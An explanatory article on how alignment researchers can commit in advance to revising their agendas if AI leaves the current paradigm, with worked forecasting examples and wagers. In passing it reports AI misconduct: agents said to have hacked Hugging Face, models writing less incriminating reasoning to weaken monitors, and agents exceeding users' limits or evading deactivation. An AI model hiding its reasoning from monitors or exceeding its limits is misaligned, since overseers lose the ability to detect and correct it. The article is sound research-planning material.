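# Committing in advance to change alignment research agendas when signs of a new AI paradigm appear

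## What it means to commit a research agenda to future evidence

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems, including systems more capable than any that exist today, to do what people intend. Researchers usually work within a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that a person or team pursues for years, with a stated reason for expecting it to help. One team may spend five years learning to catch bad intentions in the text that language models write while they work through a problem, and another may spend as long proving theorems about idealised agents. Each team hires for its agenda, builds tools for it and acquires skills that are less useful elsewhere.

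An alignment research agenda nearly always includes a guess about the future. Much of the concern in the field is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI does not exist yet, so researchers study current systems, or no system in particular, and expect the results to carry over to it. Committing an agenda to future evidence means writing down in advance which observations would count against that expectation and what the team would do if it saw them.

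### Paradigms and the continuity assumption

A paradigm here is the shared way of building frontier AI at a given time. In today's paradigm, developers pretrain large neural networks on human data, then train them further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network when its output succeeds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, describes these networks as transformers, a 2017 design that handles text in small pieces called tokens. It adds that their parameters stay frozen once training ends, and that in use they gain further capability from written reasoning, document retrieval and outside tools.

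Researchers differ on how new a method must be to count as a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues class longer memory and continual learning (a model that keeps learning after release) as evolutions of the current paradigm, since large research communities already pursue them with frontier-scale models. They reserve "shift" for more dramatic changes, such as wholly new architectures or hardware that imitates spiking neurons, and they think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) apply the term "paradigm" to smaller changes. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from several leading labs, they refer to training on human ratings, before developers began to reward models heavily for correct answers, as a "previous paradigm".

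*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the newness of a paradigm as a matter of degree. It places AI methods on a family tree, where how closely future AI is related to language models depends on which common ancestor they share. A system that still uses transformers would be a close relative, one that shares only deep learning would be a cousin, and one that shares only neural networks would be more distant still.

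The same essay argues that a new paradigm could come soon. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing that has lasted *a* years should last about *a* years more. In the rule's usual form, the chance of waiting longer than *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*), which is three quarters when *t* is a third of *a*. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to sixteen years ago, it gives the same chance within about five years. This is thin evidence, since the only facts about AI it uses are those two dates. The essay also argues, more usefully for someone planning research, that labs will not gamble on a new paradigm while scaling the old one still works, and that if scaling stalls they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they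 already have. If that is right, researchers would get little warning, and a team that waited for the stall before thinking about its agenda would have to do so in a hurry.

What a new paradigm would cost a team depends on the continuity assumption: the assumption that transformative AI will be enough like current language models for present findings to carry over. Google DeepMind lists an assumption of this kind among those behind its safety research, though elsewhere it often goes unwritten. Its weight is easiest to see in a rough formula. Let *N* be what an agenda is worth for today's systems, *p* the probability of continuity, *C* the agenda's worth for transformative AI if continuity holds, and *D* its worth if continuity fails. Then

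value = *N* + *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Being wrong about *p* does the team little harm if *D* is close to *C*, but if *D* is close to zero, halving *p* halves everything except *N*.

### Three agendas and what would undo them

The first case is the study of models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and a second system, a monitor, can scan those steps for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues explain that information in a transformer moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. So if the stack has *L* layers and a problem needs a chain of *S* steps, each depending on the last, the reasoning has to pass through text roughly *S*/*L* times, counting one step per layer. The architecture requires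 the model to use text in this way, but it doesn't ensure that humans can read the text. Readability is less secure because it is a habit that models pick up from pretraining on human language.

Either fact could stop being true. Researchers have built experimental models that pass internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers, from one step to the next in place of words, so the number of forced passages through text can drop to zero. A "looped" transformer, which runs its layers more than once before it writes anything, raises the effective *L*, so it writes less text for the same amount of computation. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the writing drift away from legible English. Written steps could also become less necessary without any new design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without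 written steps as their base models get better at predicting text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence of the same correlation. The agenda could therefore lose much of its long-term value without a change of paradigm.

The value of chain-of-thought monitoring for present systems is harder to dispute. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring would likely have caught them if it had been running.

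Interpretability, the second case, is the attempt to work out what a network is computing from its parameters and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). This work is vulnerable to changes in the network's components. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and a detailed account of how attention heads cooperate is worth little if labs stop using attention. Genewein and colleagues mention two designs, Mamba and S4, that could replace it for very long texts. They count this as an evolution, but an interpretability team might still lose years of work on its tools. Continual learning would also be a problem, because a description of a model's internals goes out of date when the parameters keep changing.

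More general techniques would probably still work. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations, so it needs some kind of activations but not attention. Interpretability might even become more important after the change that would ruin the first agenda, because reading vectors would matter more if models reasoned in them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, already proposes combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to network internals.

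The third case is theory meant to hold for any AI design. Its best-known model is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No new architecture can refute a theorem about AIXI, but the theory is far from practice. AIXI is incomputable. In its original form, the agent also stands outside the environments it considers, so it cannot reason about itself as part of the world, though a recent extension of the theory addresses this limitation. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that people may build superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to practice.

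This agenda loses its value under nearly the opposite conditions from the other two. It does badly if transformative AI arrives soon, looks much like today's models, and can be aligned with methods developed by experimenting on those models. Researchers who choose it are betting partly that AI will not keep developing along its current path, or at least that they have time, and they too should say what would change their minds. The argument for it is that if nobody can predict a paradigm shift, understanding that does not depend on the paradigm is one of the few things researchers can prepare.

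### A team that reads models' reasoning

Suppose a team studies models' written reasoning. It builds monitors, measures how often they miss misbehaviour, and looks for training methods that keep the reasoning from being misleading. Its work would be undercut if frontier models started reasoning in internal vectors instead of text.

A team in this position would have found the evidence in September 2026 confusing. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, made less of the model's thinking visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that the technique was said to be a looped transformer, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Pachocki replied that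 the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would mean *L* had at most doubled relative to a 2023 model, so long reasoning would still have to pass through text, though perhaps half as often.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found similar admissions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their newest models. They also noted that nobody had confirmed that any frontier model used a latent reasoning architecture, in which a model reasons in vectors.

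Whether the team's fear had come true depended on exactly what it feared. The answer was perhaps for "a frontier model uses recurrence", yes for "monitors work less well than they did", and no for "the text is gone". A team that had written down only "we would reconsider if models moved away from readable reasoning" could have defended any of these answers, and most people in that position will pick the one that lets them continue their current work.

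### The six parts of a commitment

A paradigm-change sign is an observable event that is more likely if AI is departing from the current paradigm than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of departure after the event equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. If a researcher gives departure a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, an event four times as likely under departure raises that chance to 50%, while an event 1.25 times as likely raises it to about 24%. Better reasoning without written steps is probably weak evidence of departure, because ordinary improvements in pretraining also produce it. It is still bad news for the team, which is a reason to state the assumption in terms of what the work needs, without using the word "paradigm".

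A full commitment has six parts. For the team above they might run as follows.

1. **The assumption.** On the tasks where misbehaviour would be most dangerous, frontier models have to reason at length in text that people can read.
2. **The observable sign.** Something an outsider can check. Davies and Bearman expect that the most immediate external signal of a move to latent reasoning would be the disappearance of inspectable reasoning from the interfaces that developers open to approved outsiders. Another candidate is the gap in performance between a monitor that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the model's actions.
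3. **The threshold.** How large a change counts, on which test. The test needs a name, because Davies and Bearman deliberately leave developers free to change their evaluation methods as better ones appear, and scores from two different tests cannot show a trend.
4. **The date.** When the team will look, and by when the sign must have appeared. Without one, "not yet" is always an available answer.
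5. **The promised action.** What the team will stop, start or reassign.
6. **The judge.** Who decides whether the threshold was met. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth came from the company that had built the model, and it answered a question about architecture when many people wanted to know about monitoring.

Partial commitments are easy to find. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results "unless and until such evaluations demonstrably lack safety value". That clause includes an action, to stop publishing, and a rough sign for when to take it, but no threshold, date or judge, so a developer could invoke it at any time or never.

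The first part, that reasoning in vectors would leave a monitor with nothing to do, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested a similar claim, with mixed results, by checking whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint when it reasoned in text or in latent form. Latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor. When the researchers turned the latent steps back into words and trained monitors on the result, they closed the gap for mathematics problems but not for question answering. Relying on a hint is much milder than concealing a plan, so the finding should not reassure the team much. It does suggest that *D* is above zero, and that a measured drop in monitoring performance would be a better trigger than a change of architecture alone.

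### Changing a belief and changing a plan

Committing to revise a belief is different from committing to stop a project. A researcher who makes the first kind of commitment agrees in advance to adopt a new probability. For example, they might agree that if frontier developers withdraw readable reasoning by a given date, they will put the chance that transformative AI reasons in text below a stated figure. A commitment to stop a project is about action, and it restricts how people, money and time can be used.

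A researcher can keep a commitment to revise their beliefs about an agenda and still reasonably continue working on it. The work may still be useful for present systems, the alternatives may be worse, or the gain from switching may not justify the disruption. For example, Pachocki's essay describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment techniques work, and says that the company's ability to rely on it is gradually declining. Pachocki then sets out a plan to improve and supplement the method, and does not suggest abandoning it. That may well be the right decision. But Pachocki had not said beforehand what level of decline would lead to what response, so readers can't tell whether staying with the method is a considered decision or inertia.

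Plans can also change while beliefs stay the same, as when another group takes over a project and does it better. So it is better for a team to write its promise to update its beliefs separately from its promise to change its plans. If it merges them, someone who doesn't want to change plans has a motive to resist the belief that would require it.

Researchers make such commitments in four main ways. A crux list sets out the agenda's cruxes, which are the beliefs that would change the choice of agenda if they changed. Forecasts, including wagers, give probabilities and dates for events that bear on those beliefs, with written rules for resolving each question. A stop condition specifies an observation that would end or redirect the work, along with a date and a judge. Hedging spreads effort over several possible paradigms so that no single outcome wastes all of it.

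## Listing the assumptions that would change the agenda if they failed

A crux list starts from a conclusion, such as "this team should spend the next three years monitoring models' reasoning", and works back to the beliefs that support it. The usual way to find those beliefs comes from double crux, a technique the Center for Applied Rationality teaches for two people who disagree. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in the Center's handbook, defines a double crux as a statement that the two people also disagree about and that could change either one's mind about the original disagreement.

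To find one, they restate their disagreement specifically enough to check, and each looks for beliefs that their own position depends on. When they find a candidate, they imagine it being true and then false, and consider whether they would really change their minds. They then repeat the process on the new statement until they reach something they can look up or test. Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true.

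Suppose one member of the monitoring team wants to carry on and another wants to switch to studying network internals. They need a more specific statement than "readable reasoning is going away", such as "by the end of 2028, at least two leading developers will have released a flagship model whose reasoning approved outsiders cannot read". If both agree that they should switch if this proves true and stay if it proves false, it is a double crux. But when the first person imagines it proving true, they may find that they would stay anyway, because the monitors still catch misbehaviour inside the labs. Then it isn't a crux for them, and the pair should discuss how useful monitoring is inside labs.

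A team writing its own list can use the same test. An assumption is a crux if the agenda beats the team's best alternative when the assumption holds and loses to it when the assumption fails. An assumption can be uncertain and important without being a crux. Some agendas also rest on several assumptions, any one of which could fail without much harm. For those agendas, the list has to state how many failures would be enough to change the agenda.

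Sabien admits that double crux has had no formal study, and warns that people who argue to win tend to hide their real crux among many supporting points. A team writing for its funder has a similar temptation. Asking someone who rejects the agenda to propose a few cruxes would help. Reading about the subject would also help. One commenter on Sabien's chapter complained that people practising the technique searched their heads for cruxes about surgery when they should have opened a textbook.

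### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The fullest published list of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The level they have in mind is a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their plan rests on five assumptions:

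1. **Current paradigm continuation.** Developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
2. **No human ceiling.** AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people.
3. **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement.** AI that automates research could speed up the development of better AI.
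5. **Approximate continuity.** Capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while computation and research effort grow gradually.

Approximate continuity is about how smoothly capabilities grow, so it could hold through a change of paradigm. The continuity assumption, that present findings will carry over to transformative AI, is closer to the first item. Oddly, the paper's opening summary lists the other four but omits that one.

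Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. This broad definition includes large language models, game-playing systems that learn by reinforcement and search through possible moves, and the software that people build around models. Their examples of what would violate the assumption are mind uploading, which means running emulations of human brains on computers, and systems that make minimal use of learning.

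The plan's "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone, suits a definition this broad, because AI systems that learn need someone to tell them which actions are good. Other parts depend on more than learning and search. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will uncover the algorithms inside trained language models, and they consider having systems explain their actions in ways that people approve of. A system that learned from scratch by trial and error, without human text, would count as continuation but could still undermine both approaches.

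The assumption would fail if progress under the current paradigm slowed to an indefinite crawl before AI could do severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven progress so far, can plausibly continue until 2030, and will keep producing more capable systems. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and they cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible in 2030. They answer the second by arguing that the current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital, that its success gives developers little reason to invest in anything else, and that no rival shows similar promise. They concede that rising costs could make a cheaper rival more attractive.

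They draw very different conclusions from the two objections. If progress stalled, the plan would "fail relatively gracefully", because much of the research would become less relevant along with the danger it is meant to reduce. If a new paradigm took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach".

A stall would make a new paradigm more likely, so the graceful failure might not last. Shah and colleagues' point about incentives holds only while the current paradigm keeps producing progress. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects any stall to last only a few months. He adds that a successor could grow quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and labs now have the computing power. Shah and colleagues think it would be hard for a new paradigm to use investments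 made for the current one as efficiently. How much of today's hardware would carry over is therefore a good candidate for a double crux.

The plan also depends on an assumption that is not among the five. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it forms new concepts while in use, because models in 2025 seemed too weak at this kind of learning. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the skill. They recommended watching this ability but didn't give a score at which goal drift would re-enter the plan. That omission matters because models have since become far better at such puzzles.

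Compared with the six parts of a full commitment, the treatment of paradigm continuation looks like this:

| Part | What the plan supplies |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A clear definition, but broader than some of the research needs |
| Observable sign | Two outcomes, a stall and a replacement, which may be clear only in retrospect |
| Threshold | None, though the supporting arguments include growth rates that could provide one |
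| Date | A horizon of 2030 for the evidence, but no date for a review |
| Promised action | A fundamental reconsideration, without naming any project that would stop |
| Judge | None |

Google DeepMind could fill several of these gaps using its own paper. For example, it could promise to review the plan if the computation used in the largest training runs failed to double in each of two consecutive years. It would also need to measure capability, since better algorithms can make up for slower growth in computation. Shah and colleagues do offer a research roadmap that they expect to revise, and they state what would prove them wrong, which few agendas do.

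### Why researchers' cruxes differ

Researchers disagree about which future to prepare for. Steven Byrnes expects AI that learns more like the human brain to succeed language models, and works on how to give such a system good motives. Seth Herd expects language models to remain the basis of advanced AI, with added abilities such as lasting memory and better planning, and works on aligning the result. Both futures would probably count as continuation under Google DeepMind's definition, since a brain-like system would still use large amounts of computation to learn, but they call for different research. Goal drift is one of the main problems for Herd, because a model with lasting memory keeps changing after its developer has tested it. In the future Byrnes expects, much of what researchers learn about the habits that language models pick up from human text may not apply.

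Byrnes and Herd might share the crux of whether, by a stated date, language models with added memory and planning will learn an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a capable new employee would, without a new learning algorithm. If they do, that should move Byrnes towards work on language models. If they don't, that should move Herd away from it, though perhaps not as far, since the additions might just need more time. Byrnes and Herd would also have to agree on what counts as a new learning algorithm. If a lab let a model keep updating its parameters after release, Herd might call that an added ability while Byrnes called it a step towards brain-like AI.

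A team that expects a brain-like system to overtake language models may learn little from years without signs of one, because such a system might look unimpressive until shortly before it did so. If it would give no public sign until the final year, a quiet 2027 is about equally likely whether or not a successor is coming in 2030, so it is almost no evidence either way. The team can, however, list now the abilities it thinks language models cannot gain, and count every year in which they gain some of them as evidence against its view.

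Alexander asks how new a paradigm would have to be, and a team can apply that question to its own assumptions by marking the latest landmark in AI that its results depend on. The family tree in his Astral Codex Ten essay includes neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. Monitoring written reasoning depends on chain of thought, and detailed accounts of attention depend on the transformer. Probes need only deep learning, and theorems about ideal agents need none of these landmarks. Prominent critics of language models disagree about how much a new paradigm would change. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. A team that relies on probes could lose little if LeCun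 is right.

A crux only has to move a belief far enough to change a decision, and people can estimate in advance how far the answer would move them. It doesn't have to settle whether a new paradigm is coming, which probably no sign available today could do. Before it works, the eventual successor looks much like all the proposals that will fail. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, similarly argues that if a single question were likely to bring two sides of a disagreement much closer, they would probably disagree less already.

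### A test of cruxes on AI risk

The most careful attempt to measure cruxes about AI dealt with catastrophic risk, but its method also applies to paradigms. That work grew out of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) estimated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's estimates.

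The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. The 22 participants were 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

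At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate explains only part of even this small convergence, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

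The team later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle mentions the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the original report had "potential and pitfalls". In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who have taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

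### Value of information and value of discrimination

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know what would change people's minds in future. They collected forecasts on 33 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about events by 2030. For each one, participants gave the chance of a Yes and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was Yes. The researchers then calculated the estimate that a No would imply. Let *b* be someone's present belief, *q* the chance of a Yes, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ the beliefs they would hold after a Yes and a No. To be consistent, these have to satisfy

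*b* = *q* × *b*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *b*₀.

In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant believes that the risk is 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a Yes. A Yes would lower the estimate to 6.2% and a No would raise it to 29.7%. So there is a 20% chance of moving 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving 4.7 points, and the expected movement is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points.

Each half of the sum contributes the same amount, about 3.8 points. This is always true for a consistent forecaster, who cannot expect their forecast to move in a known direction. If an unlikely event would move the forecast a lot, then the forecast must move slightly the other way when the event doesn't happen.

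The value of information is how much knowing the answer to a question would change one person's belief, in expectation. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. The following formula, with base-10 logarithms, reproduces their published figures:

value of information = *q* × *K*(*b*₁, *b*) + (1 − *q*) × *K*(*b*₀, *b*),

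where *K*(*x*, *b*) = *x* log(*x*/*b*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *b*)).

*K* is the gain in accuracy, on a standard scoring rule for forecasts, that someone who believes *x* expects from stating *x* instead of *b*. In the example above, the crux has a value of information of about 0.013. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.244, so the crux is about 5% as informative. At least half of the people in each group had a crux this good or better. The same crux looks stronger in percentage points, because the oracle would move this person's forecast by an expected 37.5 points and the crux would move it a fifth as far. Anyone who reports how good a crux is should therefore name the scale.

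Neither scale shows whether the crux would change a plan. Suppose the 25% is a team's estimate that AI will leave the current paradigm by 2030, and the team would change its agenda at 40%. A question that could move the estimate to 6.2% or 29.7% would not change the agenda. A second question has only a 10% chance of a Yes, but a Yes would raise the estimate to 60%, while a No would lower it to about 21%. Its expected movement is slightly smaller, at 7 points, but a team choosing what to watch should prefer it because it could change the agenda.

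The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question would reduce two people's disagreement, in expectation, and it is negative if the answer would push them further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary case in which this value is close to its maximum. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. This is a double crux of the kind Sabien describes, since both accept the same if-then statements, and by 2030 they would almost entirely agree.

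### The best shared crux

The real participants found nothing like that. Their best shared crux was whether METR, or a project with similar objectives, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave a 15% chance of a Yes and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. After a Yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. After a No, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and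 colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, about 5% less than before. (Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7.)

So these two views move closer together on this crux only if nothing happens by the deadline. The second-ranked shared crux, which is closer to a sign of a paradigm change, is whether the computation needed for the best performance on a major benchmark will fall a hundredfold within a single month. The concerned side would also become slightly less worried if this had not happened by 2030, going from 25% to about 23%.

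For both concerned participants and sceptics, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Concerned participants would have updated most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The same news would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate, so this question was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. But a research community is slow to respond if everyone waits for everyone else, so "respected colleagues leave the agenda" is a poor crux unless those colleagues have written down what would make them leave.

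Some questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and self-preservation whatever their goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value to the median person in either group. One participant complained that the forecast was "extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging". Growth in the American economy was also worthless as a crux, partly because many participants did not see 4% growth as clearly connected to AI risk.

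The METR question is still open. It could resolve Yes at any time but cannot resolve No until the end of 2030. The Institute does not appear to have declared a Yes or published revised forecasts from the participants, though relevant evidence has accumulated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks, and rated incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their users' limits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a benchmark, RepliBench, that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, copying them to new computers, acquiring resources, and staying out of human control.

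To answer the question, someone still has to judge whether leading models have all three of the abilities it names, and whether they have them outside a test. An evaluator could find strong evidence for each ability separately and never publish that overall conclusion. A team that uses another organisation's findings as its sign should ask whether that organisation plans to publish a conclusion in the form the team needs, and should name its own judge if it doesn't.

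Researchers will also be able to check whether participants revise their beliefs as they predicted. Yael has in effect predicted ending up at 19.4% if the answer is No, although nobody promised to revise anything. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, is known for finding that experts often update less than their own earlier forecasts imply. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's good record on the 2030 questions should increase trust in its forecast for 2100. An alignment team would face the same question if its list had worked well for near-term signs and it still had to decide about transformative AI.

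The study also shows little about how cruxes combine, because the researchers did not ask for forecasts that depended on several answers at once. Someone might keep an agenda if models' reasoning stopped being readable, or if models kept learning after release, but abandon it if both happened. The Institute's work on conditional trees is an attempt to address this. A conditional tree starts with one question, splits into Yes and No branches, and adds further questions to each, with probabilities that depend on the earlier answers. Every path ends in an estimate of the outcome people care about.

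To find good questions for its trees, the Institute interviewed experts and then asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Questions from this process that resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most engagement on two forecasting platforms. Eight people is a small sample, but the difference suggests that popular questions, perhaps including those in public markets on AI architectures, are a poor source of cruxes. Each yes-or-no question also doubles the number of paths through a tree, so three questions make eight paths, which a team could work through in an afternoon, while ten make 1,024.

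## Forecasting questions, prediction markets and wagers on paradigm change

A crux is useful for planning only if someone can tell whether it has come true. Nobody can check "language models will hit a wall" until somebody specifies which models, what counts as a wall and by when. A forecasting question settles these points in advance by stating a proposition, a date and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding the outcome. People then give probabilities for the proposition.

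After the date, a scoring rule grades each forecast. Under the widely used Brier score, someone who gave the event a probability *p* takes a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. For a forecast of 98%, the penalty is 0.0004 if the event happens and 0.96 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 64%, it is 0.13 if the event happens and 0.41 if it doesn't.

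Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the probabilities that its users submit. Manifold runs prediction markets in play money, where a "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, so the price serves as a rough group forecast. A wager between two people reveals less, because it shows only that one person's estimate is above the probability implied by the odds and the other's is below it.

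### The Rush–Frankle wager

Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine-learning researcher, that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market page reproduces the proposition but gives no stakes, list of benchmarks or definition of "Transformer-like". One trader who followed the link to the wager's own site complained of finding no details there either.

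Metaculus has a matching question from 2024, written by the users will_aldred and elifland. The latest available readings are months old and predate the September 2026 reports about the design of GPT-6 Astra.

| Platform | Date of reading | Chance of "yes" | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | 22 November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
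| Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

The two groups answered nearly the same question, yet their answers differed by 34 points, which is a large gap. The vagueness of "Transformer-like" may explain part of it, since a trader who is certain about the technology can still be unsure how someone will interpret the term. Traders may also dislike tying up their play money, but this is probably not the main reason, because anyone sure of a "yes" in April could have bought at 64 and collected 100 about eight months later, a return of 56%.

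The Metaculus question about January 2027 stood at 98%, while an older question on the site about December 2025, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), stood at 94% with 66 forecasters. The later date should normally have the lower probability, although the two questions are worded differently and transformers can lose the lead and regain it. Some of the forecasts were probably out of date.

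### How designs can shift while the answer stays the same

The hardest cases for this wager are hybrids, which mix attention with recurrent or state-space layers. An attention layer compares the current token with every earlier one, so it must keep a record of them all. Recurrent and state-space layers instead update a fixed-size summary with each token, so they need fewer computing resources to process long texts.

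The two are closer than they sound. In attention, each token *s* supplies a key *k* and a value *v*, and the current token *t* supplies a query *q* that determines how much of each value to take. In the simplest form of "linear" attention, the output is

*y*ₜ = Σ (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ) *v*ₛ, summed over all tokens *s* up to *t*.

Since *q*ₜ is the same in every term, the model can add up the rest as it goes along. It keeps a table *S* and computes

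*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, and then *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ.

That is a recurrent network. If the model multiplies *S*ₜ₋₁ by a number below one at each step, so that older tokens fade, the result is a simple state-space layer. The wager's outcome can therefore depend on whether a model includes this factor.

Question writers differ on what counts as a transformer. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model counts if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. A model with five ordinary attention layers and 35 state-space layers would fail that test, unless someone argues that the state-space layers are a variant of linear attention. On the market for the Rush–Frankle wager, a trader asked about Jamba, a similar hybrid. The reply was that a combination would count as long as the added parts would not be breakthroughs on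 their own, which leaves open whether a state-space layer is a breakthrough. Another trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and being told that they count if the experts are transformers.

Developers could replace attention a few layers at a time, and a lenient judge could keep ruling that the paradigm had not changed. How much that would matter depends on the alignment agenda.

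| Change | "Transformer-like"? | Detailed study of attention | Reading written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space layers replace most attention layers | Disputed | Loses most of its object | Probably little affected |
| The model runs its transformer layers many times per token | Yes | Needs new tools | Could lose much of its value |
| Same design, heavier reinforcement learning | Yes | Little affected | Could lose much of its value |

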